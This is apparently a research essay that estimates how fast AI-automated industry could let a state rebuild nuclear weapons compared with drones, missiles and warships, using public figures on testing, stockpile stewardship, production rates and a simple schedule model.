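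A design fault is more dangerous than a manufacturing fault because every copy shares it. If each of ten weapons independently had a one-in-eight chance of failing, the state could expect eight or nine to work. If the one-in-eight chance applied to the design, either nearly all of them would likely work or none would. A test mostly protects against the second outcome, and it uses up a tenth of the arsenal. With a hundred weapons, a test uses up only 1%, so the shortage of fissile material is a much weaker reason to avoid testing than it was at the beginning.

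Simple designs tend to be heavy and to need more fissile material. A state that chose one to avoid a test might spend longer enriching uranium and end up with a weapon that could be carried by its aircraft but not its missiles.

### A new advanced design

A state has the most reason to test when it wants a weapon it has never built. The Livermore laboratory's first two tests, both of unfamiliar designs, failed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in June 1967, in its sixth test. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, and outsiders still argue about what kind of device it used in the largest. Indian scientists have publicly disagreed about whether the hydrogen bomb they tested in 1998 worked properly.

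In 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered what countries with long testing experience could still learn from explosions of different sizes. A Hoover Institution analysis of current US policy summarises the council's findings.

| Yield, in TNT equivalent | What the tests could offer |
| --- | --- |
| Up to about 2 kg | Some help to Russia in maintaining or modernising its weapons, little to the United States |
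| 1 to 100 tons | Partial checks of design software, modernised arsenals and new low-yield weapons |
| Several tests of several kilotons each | New types of strategic weapon outside past test experience |

The council thought it unlikely that the United States, Russia or China could deploy the weapons in the last row without such tests. A state that had conducted fewer tests in the past would presumably be even less likely to manage it.

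Extra robots can't eliminate the wait between tests, because designers need the result of one test before they can settle the next design. China averaged about six months between tests on the way to its hydrogen bomb. At that pace, four tests would span a year and a half. AI could shorten the analysis between tests, perhaps a great deal.

A rearming state can usually avoid this delay by going back to its old warheads. It would need a new design if the old warheads no longer suited its delivery vehicles, but rebuilding the old missile with automated industry would probably be easier than showing that a new warhead works.

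### How the United States certifies weapons without exploding them

Since 1993 the United States has relied on a programme called stockpile stewardship. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (2020), a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* article on test readiness, lists the programme's parts as experiments, modelling and simulation, surveillance of the stockpile, and evaluation of what any changes might do.

Scientists check weapons simulations against results from the old explosive tests, because software that can't reproduce those results can't be trusted on anything else. The NNSA runs its simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer that can do 1.8 quintillion calculations a second. Experiments supply data that the old tests did not. In a subcritical experiment, scientists study nuclear material under extreme conditions without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service's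 *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 34 of these between the 1992 moratorium and May 2024, and the NNSA wants to do three a year by the end of the decade. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to fuse small amounts of hydrogen. In April 2025, an experiment there released 8.6 megajoules of energy, about four times the 2.08 megajoules of laser light used.

The last part is expert judgement. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command assess the safety, reliability and performance of the arsenal and report their findings to the president and Congress. They must also consider whether any problem calls for an explosive test. The assessments are classified.

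The laboratories express their confidence in a weapon as the ratio of its margin to its uncertainty. The margin *m* is the amount by which the weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and the uncertainty *u* is how far that expectation could be wrong. Confidence is high if *m*/*u* is well above 1. For example, a remade old weapon with a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, in arbitrary units, has a ratio of 2.5. A new weapon with the same margin but an uncertainty of 12 has a ratio of about 0.8, so it might fail even though its expected performance is above the minimum. A state can improve the ratio by choosing a more conservative design or by learning more about the weapon.

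Williams asked Congress for $4.6 billion for further research in fiscal year 2027, including $910 million for computing, $914 million for fusion and $1.5 billion for assessment work such as the subcritical experiments. Government auditors quoted by The Cipher Brief found that the W87-1, the new missile warhead, needs data from equipment that was still under development in 2023. An automated industry could build the computers and laboratories, but it could recreate lost test results only by testing again.

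### Whether AI could replace the tests

Official accounts of AI at the weapons laboratories in 2025 and 2026 describe plans more than results. Williams said that the NNSA would use El Capitan's computing power in the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that combines AI with supercomputers. The aim is to speed up the discovery, improvement and manufacture of new materials and weapon designs. The agency is also introducing AI into its computer networks, including classified ones, and one of its offices assesses military uses of AI.

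The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the NNSA to give two briefings, one on AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship and one on readiness for an explosive test. Williams's testimony contains no example of AI settling a question about whether a weapon would work.

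One likely use is to imitate slow simulations. If a full simulation takes a week, engineers can train a model on a few thousand of them and then try a new variation in seconds. This lets them search far more designs and find out which assumptions matter most. But the model reproduces the errors of the simulations it was trained on. It can reduce the part of *u* that comes from too little computing time, but not the part that comes from never having measured how a material behaves.

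Over thirty years of American practice support the view that models can replace explosive tests. The NNSA's administrator said in August 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" for the country to test. The Hoover Institution points out that no US official has made a technical case since then, even though President Trump has called for testing. This suggests that officials know of no technical need, since those who wanted to test would have had good reason to mention one.

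However, this record concerns weapons close to ones the country had already exploded. A model can fit every old test and still be wrong about a design that works outside the range of those tests. Classified data are also scarce, as Bajema and Zarka stressed. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service fear that the NNSA's new warheads will lead to "demands to resume explosive testing".

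Some of the best evidence that weapons designers can still learn from explosive tests comes from opponents of American testing. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that renewed testing would let Russia and China catch up, since the United States has carried out more tests and has much better computational tools. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025), a Defense News article, agreed that other countries would use the chance to close the gap. This argument makes sense only if those countries can't learn the same things from computers now.

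An old design could probably be rebuilt without explosive tests. For a new design, the best public judgement still dates from 2012, before nearly all of modern AI. Capable AI might find better physical models, and robots could run hundreds of subcritical experiments in the time people have taken to run one or two. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

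The laboratories could partly check a model without new explosive tests by building it from part of the test archive and having it predict the rest. The check would be much harder to pass, and more relevant, if they left out a whole family of designs rather than a few random tests. The United States has over a thousand tests and could leave out many of them, but a state with 45 would have too few to do this, and South Africa would have had none.

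The NNSA intends to demonstrate novel weapon systems within two years and to have them ready for use within another two. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* puts the proposed budget at $499 million, up from $305 million the year before. If the NNSA succeeds, outsiders will learn whether its laboratories are willing to certify such a weapon without an explosive test, but not whether the weapon works.

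### How long a test takes to prepare

Official figures for the United States range from months to three years, partly because they refer to different kinds of test.

| Test | Time from the order | Status of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick test with few measuring instruments | Months | A Pentagon official's estimate |
| Existing weapon with few instruments | Up to 36 months | Government policy since 2022 |
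| Underground test in general | 24 to 36 months | Policy since 1993 |
| Fully instrumented test | Two years | A goal proposed by an outside analyst |

The first figure comes from Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*, which quotes the official Drew Walter. The policy figures come from the Congressional Research Service. Scheber (2025) proposed the two-year goal and wants Congress to fund it, which suggests that the country could not meet it now. The NNSA must be able to test within 36 months, which doesn't contradict an official who thinks a minimal test could happen sooner.

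The same National Research Council study found that, when preparing for a test, complying with environmental, health and safety regulations would take longer than the technical work or restoring the equipment. The president can waive those regulations by declaring a national emergency. According to ExchangeMonitor, the NNSA assumes in its plans that a president would take a step like this before ordering a test.

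Pakistan tested in May 1998, 17 days after India began its tests, at a site it had prepared years before. A rearming state would be unlikely to have a site ready on the first day, but it could start preparing one at once, and robots are suited to tunnelling and laying cables.

A simple test would therefore probably be ready before the first weapon, even on the fast schedule of 12 to 14 months, but a fully instrumented one might not be. Engineers need the instruments to understand a new design, but leaders who only want to know whether an old one still explodes need much less instrumentation. In that case *P* would not matter, and *A* could be as short as the time it takes to read the yield.

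### American policy since October 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), from the arms control project Deep Cuts, notes that Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater vehicle. Those were tests of delivery systems, so it was unclear what the American equivalent would be.

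Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the president meant tests without a nuclear explosion, but the White House did not confirm this at the time, according to the Arms Control Association. In February 2026, however, the State Department accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said the United States was ready to respond in kind. Yeaw ruled out a return to enormous atmospheric explosions and gave no date for testing, according to AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026).

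China called the accusation "outright lies". The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty recorded two very small seismic events that day, too weak for it to identify their cause. Yeaw put the yield at ten tons or more, but the organisation's network is built to recognise explosions of about 500 tons and above. The public evidence therefore can't confirm or refute the accusation, although the US government may have other information.

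Spending has not followed the announcement. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) reports that the NNSA's record budget request contains no separate item for explosive tests, and the agency has had no separate fund for test readiness since 2010. In September the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

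A year after the announcement, the United States had still not exploded a weapon. In remarks published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball described testing as something Trump had threatened and said nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against China and Russia. The same week, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration was seeking such visits with China. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes the agreement without mentioning testing.

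### Tests as proof for rivals

Since October 2025, the argument for American testing has been about equality with Russia and China. Yeaw spoke of an "intolerable disadvantage", but no official has named a warhead that needs a test. A rearming state could also test for political reasons, even if its engineers saw no need to.

To deter an attack, a state needs its enemies to believe that its weapons work. The clearest evidence is an explosion large enough for other countries to recognise. An experiment with a yield of a few kilograms might teach the designers something, but it would not convince other countries that the weapons work.

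A former nuclear power needs this proof less than North Korea did. If it once tested dozens of weapons, its enemies would probably assume that it could rebuild one. A government that thinks a bomb has only a 50% chance of destroying its capital would still treat it as a threat. Israel has deterred its neighbours for decades without a confirmed test.

Testing early also carries a risk. A state that explodes one of its two weapons has only one left, and it gives its enemies a reason to act before it makes more. If it waits until it has thirty, it can test one and still have 29, which leaves it much safer. Pakistan waited around eight years to test. A political test can therefore come after rearmament, and it delays the arsenal only if leaders decide that untested weapons don't count as one.

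## Whether conventional arsenals would be rebuilt sooner

On the fastest schedules for automated industry, a rearming state could finish its first new nuclear weapon in about a year, with or without a test. Some conventional arms would return sooner, and others probably later. Ukrainian factories make more than 10,000 drones a day, while an American shipyard needs about ten years to build a destroyer.

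### Drones

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Output grew fivefold in two years, doubling about every ten months. That is faster than Binder's automated economy, which doubles in 1.2 years, although a single industry can draw workers, parts and money from the rest of the economy. At the 2025 rate, Ukraine makes 100,000 drones in about nine days, which is roughly the number of combat drones the United States makes in a year.

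Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ by about a factor of two. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's figure of 10 million and his target of 20 million. TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* gives independent analysts' estimate of 5 to 6 million. Some of the gap may come from counting factory capacity instead of actual output. In *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council puts capacity at over 8 million a year for FPV drones alone, which are small drones steered through an onboard camera. More than 160 companies make them.

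Money seems to limit Ukrainian drone output more than factory time does. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, links the growth in output to a record 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion) that the state set aside for Ukrainian-made drones. A deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that the country could make 20 million drones a year if its allies committed enough resources, TechRadar reports. The industry started slowly. Drone makers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion, partly because they had little experience of mass production. But Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that monthly FPV capacity rose from 20,000 in 2024 to 200,000 in 2025.

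(Delivery is quick too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026), gives an average of nine days from order to receipt, but only for items already in stock.)

Russia's jet-powered attack drones are a better test of how soon a new weapon can reach mass production. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* says the process took about two and a half years. Russia spent part of that time on the Geran-3, which it dropped after the drone proved too slow to escape Ukrainian interceptors. Russia test-launched its successor, the Geran-4, in the last three months of 2025. By September 2026 it was reportedly making about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, using small Chinese jet engines imported as civilian goods.

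The monthly figure is uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000, and Ukrainian military intelligence gave about 4,000 in October. On any of these figures, the Geran-4 went from test launches to large-scale production in less than a year.

Drone production can also depend on a material that is slow to produce. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output of Russia's Shahed-type drones by 78%, but only by 2029. Unlike the fissile material in a nuclear weapon, however, carbon fibre has substitutes. Russia builds decoy drones from plywood and polystyrene foam.

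### Missiles and interceptors

American missiles take much longer to replace. The 39-day air campaign against Iran in early 2026 used up large parts of several stocks. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how long each will take to recover. PrSM and JASSM missiles need several months to a year, and the ship-launched SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors need about two years. Tomahawk cruise missiles and the Patriot and THAAD interceptors need three years or more.

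The losses have grown since that estimate. Small Wars Journal puts the pre-war stock of the latest Patriot interceptors at 2,330 and losses in the first 39 days at 1,060 to 1,430. By July the United States had used about 65% of its Patriot stock and had fewer than 1,000 left, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026).

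These times are how long a stock takes to recover, which depends on how many missiles the country fired and how many it had already ordered. The JASSM will recover quickly because the Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade. A new order takes much longer to fill, and CSIS concludes that the problem today is time rather than money. For the JASSMs in the 2027 budget, it expects six months to sign a contract, 36 months until the first delivery and another 11 months to finish the batch.

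Those 36 months could be shortened. Lead times lengthen when orders exceed a factory's capacity or when allies are ahead in the queue. Mark Cancian of the same think tank, quoted in Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*, says the government could restore its THAAD and Patriot stocks sooner by making allies wait. Low demand also kept the production lines small. The United States ordered an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade and now makes fewer than 200 a year, though the manufacturer aims to raise capacity to more than 1,000.

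Russia has sustained higher rates for some comparable weapons. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* cites Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russian factories frequently exceed their target of 80 Kh-101 cruise missiles a month and produce up to 65 Iskander-M ballistic missiles. The same estimates include signs of haste, as some Kh-101s failed to separate properly from the bomber and whole batches went back to the factory. Russia also suspended production of the hypersonic Kinzhal missile because it kept missing its targets, and made only a little over 30 Zircons, which are also hypersonic, in seven months.

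A simple weapon can sometimes do the job of a complex one. Just Security describes Ukrainian forces shooting down drones with the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs about $2,500, instead of Patriot missiles, which cost more than $3 million each. Ukraine used about 700 advanced Patriots in four winter months, more than the roughly 600 that Lockheed Martin made in a year. But a Sting can't stop a ballistic missile, so a state facing that threat would still have to wait for complex interceptors like the Patriot.

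### Warships

The slowest conventional arms take longer to build than any of the fast nuclear schedules. Labs (2026), in *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs*, told Congress that American yards now need nine to ten years to build a destroyer or submarine. WorkBoat's *CBO assesses cost of Navy's new battleship program, shipbuilding plan* reports a later estimate of about 11 years for a destroyer.

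| Weapon | What the figure measures | Time | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian drones | Making 100,000 at the 2025 rate | 9 days | Calculated from Euromaidan Press |
| Geran-4 jet drone | From test launches to thousands a month | Under a year | UNITED24 Media |
| PrSM and JASSM missiles | Restoring the US stock | Several months to a year | CSIS |
| SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors | Restoring the US stock | About 2 years | CSIS |
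| Tomahawk, THAAD and Patriot | Restoring the US stock | 3 years or more | CSIS |
| US destroyer or submarine | Building one | 9 to 10 years | Labs |
| US aircraft carrier, Ford class | Building one | 10 to 11 years | Labs |

Much of the decade is avoidable, because in the 2000s the industry built destroyers and submarines in five to six years. Labs thinks the shortage of experienced workers is probably the largest cause of recent delays. Yards struggle to hire, and a generation of skilled staff has retired or soon will. Automated industry would address this shortage. Suppliers are another weak point, since about 70% of the companies that make critical submarine parts have no competitor.

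Starting construction too early has also caused delays. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026) describes a frigate whose functional design was only 87% complete more than three years after construction began. The Navy has since cancelled four of the six ships it had ordered. AI could presumably finish a design before construction started. But large investments in the industry have not yet fixed the wider problem of late ships. Destroyers under construction were 8 to 33 months late in 2025 and 22 to 58 months late a year later.

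### Pimpale's forecast of cheaper weapons

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The forecast mainly concerns missiles, satellites and interceptors. Pimpale's main point is that aerospace companies spend much of their money on office work, which AI may soon be able to do.

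According to their financial accounts, the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% to 22% on administration. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of what they sell, including technicians, engineers and parts.

If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would therefore fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale answers that the price of parts also consists largely of design and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. That makes the tenfold figure possible, but the accounts of two companies are weak evidence for it.

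A cheaper missile would not necessarily arrive sooner, even if the forecast is right about cost. Suppose a government can buy ten interceptors for the price of one, but each order still takes 36 months to produce its first delivery. It will have far more interceptors in the fourth year but no new ones before then. Lower costs and faster delivery go together where engineers' work sets the schedule, as when a new part needs a design or a contract needs months of negotiation. They go together much less when a finished part has to undergo an endurance test. Pimpale expects cheap intellectual labour to make building quicker as well, but gives no build times.

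### A combined schedule

The durations from the nuclear steps and from these conventional weapons can go into one schedule. Suppose each step takes

*F* + *V*/*k* months,

where *F* is the floor, *V* is the part that automation can shorten, and *k* is how many times faster automation makes that part. Human workers in a hurry correspond to *k* = 1.

The inputs in the next table are illustrative. The total for each step at *k* = 1 has some historical basis unless marked as a guess, but the split of each total into a floor and a variable part is always a guess.

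| Step | *F* | *V* | Basis for the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make the non-nuclear parts | 2 | 10 | US estimates of about a year for Iran's weapon work |
| Inspect and restore stored pits | 1 | 5 | Guess |
| Build and equip a core workshop, and rehearse | 3 | 45 | Harney and colleagues' four years with HEU in hand |
| Adapt a civil enrichment plant and enrich the first batch | 1 | 5 | Guess |
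| Build a plutonium reactor | 2 | 34 | Between Hanford's pace and China's |
| Irradiate, cool and separate the fuel | 3 | 2 | Hanford, four to five months |
| Make the first core | 1 | 2 | Los Alamos, three months |
| Assemble and check the weapon | 0.5 | 0.5 | Guess |

The state is a former nuclear power that kept the drawings of a tested design. It works openly, does not test, and builds any separation plant at the same time as the reactor, and nobody attacks it. Assigning all of Harney and colleagues' four years to the core workshop probably overstates how long that step takes, since those years include other work.

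At *k* = 10, a state that starts with nothing needs 5.4 months for the reactor and another 3.2 for the fuel, so the plutonium is ready after 8.6 months. The workshop is ready by month 7.5. Making the core takes 1.2 months and assembly about half a month, which gives 10.4 months in total. The same calculation applies to the other three starting points, which are stored pits, stored material and civil nuclear plants only.

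The example of a simple conventional weapon is a long-range drone, and the example of a complex one is a destroyer. Setting up the drone factory takes 0.5 + 5.5/*k* months, and making and testing the first batch takes 0.5 + 0.5/*k* months. For the destroyer, the state first builds a shipyard, which takes 2 + 22/*k* months, and then the ship, which takes 6 + 54/*k* months. At *k* = 1, the ship alone takes five years, as it did in the early 2000s.

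| Weapon and starting point | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | Slowest preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone, no factory | 7 | 3 | 1.6 | Drone factory |
| Nuclear, stored pits | 13 | 6 | 3.6 | Non-nuclear parts |
| Nuclear, stored material | 52 | 20 | 9.3 | Core workshop |
| Nuclear, civil plants only | 52 | 20 | 9.3 | Core workshop |
| Nuclear, nothing | 52 | 20 | 10.4 | Core workshop, then plutonium |
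| Destroyer, no shipyard | 84 | 33 | 15.6 | The ship itself |

(All times are in months to the first weapon.)

For the state that starts with nothing, the slowest step changes as automation improves. At *k* = 1 the workshop takes 48 months and the plutonium 41. Both take 13 months at *k* = 4.5, and above that the plutonium takes longer because the reactor and fuel together have a floor of five months, compared with three for the workshop. On these inputs, plutonium production can therefore never delay the weapon by more than two months.

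That result depends heavily on the reactor. If people needed five years to build it, about as long as China's quickest recent power station took, plutonium would be the slow step at every value of *k*. The first weapon would then take 69, 27 or 12.8 months, depending on *k*.

### When nuclear weapons would come last

In this schedule the drone is always ready first, then the nuclear weapon, then the destroyer. If the state starts with a working shipyard, the destroyer is ready sooner, at 11.4 months for *k* = 10, but that is still a month later than the nuclear weapon of a state that starts with nothing. The destroyer would be ready first only above *k* = 31, and by two weeks at most, which is effectively a tie given how rough the inputs are.

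The result changes more if automation doesn't speed up every kind of work equally. Robots could be slower at core work than at shipbuilding because there is no commercial market for pits. Suppose *k* is 10 for everything except building the core workshop and making the core, where it is 3. The first nuclear weapon then takes about 20 months for any state without stored pits, while the destroyer still takes under 16. The destroyer is finished first if the speed-up for core work is below about 4.3.

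Nuclear weapons would be rebuilt after nearly all conventional arms if robots proved much worse at nuclear work than at other work. Otherwise, the schedule supports only the weaker claim that nuclear weapons would be rebuilt after simple conventional arms.

Comparing first weapons also slightly favors conventional forces, since one drone or one destroyer is not an arsenal. Replacing 65% of the Patriot stock would require about 1,500 missiles. That would take more than two years at the current rate of 650 a year, even if allies received none, or about nine months at 2,000 a year, the rate Lockheed Martin is aiming for. American yards have recently delivered 1.1 attack submarines a year, so twenty would take 18 years. A pit plant that makes 80 cores a year would supply a hundred warheads in 15 months. A state could therefore rebuild a modest nuclear arsenal before a navy, even if it finished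 its first ship before its first warhead.

### Missiles and submarines to carry the weapons

A warhead is of limited use without a missile, aircraft or submarine to carry it, and conventional industry builds those. A state that kept suitable aircraft could use them for its first few weapons. Otherwise, its nuclear arsenal would not be ready until it had built both the warheads and the vehicles to carry them.

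The table adds a new missile to the schedule. Of the 36 months that CSIS gives for producing the JASSM, it treats 6 as a fixed minimum and 30 as time that automation can shorten. For the submarine, the table uses the destroyer's inputs. This is generous because a missile submarine also needs a nuclear reactor if the state wants it to stay hidden for months.

| Months until ready | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
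| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warhead from stored pits | 13 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Warhead from stored material | 52 | 20 | 9.3 |
| New missile | 36 | 16 | 9 |
| New missile submarine, no shipyard | 84 | 33 | 15.6 |

Building a missile would delay only a state with stored pits, which could have its warhead in under four months at *k* = 10 and then wait more than five months for the missile. A state that has to make cores would have its missile first. If the leaders insist on submarines, the submarine would be finished last whatever the state's starting point, and the fissile material would hardly affect the completion date.

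The American missile submarine programme shows how long that wait can be. The Navy bought the first Columbia-class boat in its 2021 budget. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Acceleration plan pulls first Columbia sub delivery back to 2028, 65% complete* (2026) reports that the Navy has recovered nine months of a delay, which puts delivery in 2028, about seven years after purchase. Oakley puts the boat at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. The programme has been the Navy's top priority since 2013, so neglect can't explain the delay.

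The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) names only two American shipyards that can build nuclear-powered ships. The missiles are less of a problem, because the Navy is refurbishing its Tridents to last until about 2040 and will move them from its old submarines to the new ones. Britain's submarines also carry American-made Tridents. A state that scrapped its warheads but kept its missiles and submarines, or had an ally willing to supply them, would avoid the slowest part of the schedule.

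Arms-control negotiators could limit submarines and large missiles, which are much easier to count than warhead cores. A state that had given up these submarines and missiles would take longer to rebuild a force that could survive an attack. The limit would be weakest in an economy that already made rockets for commercial launches, since it would have many of the factories needed to build missiles.

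### How many weapons would matter

A state that wants to keep a stronger neighbour from invading may value its tenth warhead far more than its ten-thousandth drone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy argued that nuclear deterrence limits what even a state with a large lead in AI can impose on nuclear-armed adversaries. On that view, rebuilding conventional arsenals first would have little lasting effect on the balance of power, which would change again when the first nuclear weapons arrived.

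Pimpale disputes that deterrence would last. A state with a large lead in AI might use radar satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to track the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. These systems have been too expensive so far, but Pimpale thinks AI could bring the price down. In the article's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops costs $1 million. Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

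Missile defence changes how many weapons a rearming state needs. If the defence stops each warhead with probability *q*, and successes and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* warheads gets through is

1 − *q*^*n*.

The table shows how many warheads give a 95% chance, and how long they take to make after the first one if the state produces 80 a year.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads needed | Time after the first warhead |
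| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | Under 3 weeks |
| 90% | 29 | 4 months |
| 99% | 299 | 3.7 years |

Treating each interception as independent is a strong assumption, because a fault in the defence's software might let every warhead through and a very good defence might stop them all. The number also leaves out warheads that an enemy destroys on the ground. Still, the table shows that the delay before the first weapon matters most against a weak defence, where it accounts for nearly all of the wait. Against a very good defence, a few months' difference in the start date is minor, and the state needs more pit plants and reactors, which an automated economy would be well placed to build. At 1,000 pits a year, the Rocky Flats rate, producing the pits for 299 warheads would take under four months.

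### Whether rivals would have time to respond

At *k* = 10, a state would have a weapon in under 11 months from any of the four starting points in the schedule, and in under four months from stored pits. Rivals would therefore have less than the year's warning that American officials wanted from the 2015 Iran deal, even though the drones would have been rebuilt long before. At *k* = 3, rivals would have that year's warning unless the state had stored pits.

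Rivals would have AI too, and they could carry out air strikes like those on Iran in June 2025 with weapons they already had. Agreeing that a state is rearming and deciding what to do about it takes time, and AI probably would not speed up those decisions as much as it speeds up factories. A rival that wanted more interceptors before it acted would wait about three years at today's pace. At *k* = 10, with the missile's inputs, the wait would be nine months, which is longer than a state with stored pits needs for its first weapon.

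The early return of drones would give rivals little useful warning, since almost any state would build them for ordinary defence, but it could make a later attack harder. A state starting from nothing at *k* = 10 would have drones in its second month, while its reactor was still under construction. Cheap interceptors could then protect the site from other drones. Missiles that could stop aircraft or ballistic missiles would arrive only around month nine, after the plutonium had left the reactor. For most of the programme the plants would have little protection from a serious air attack, so rivals who meant to use force would do best to strike early, before they could be sure what the state was building.
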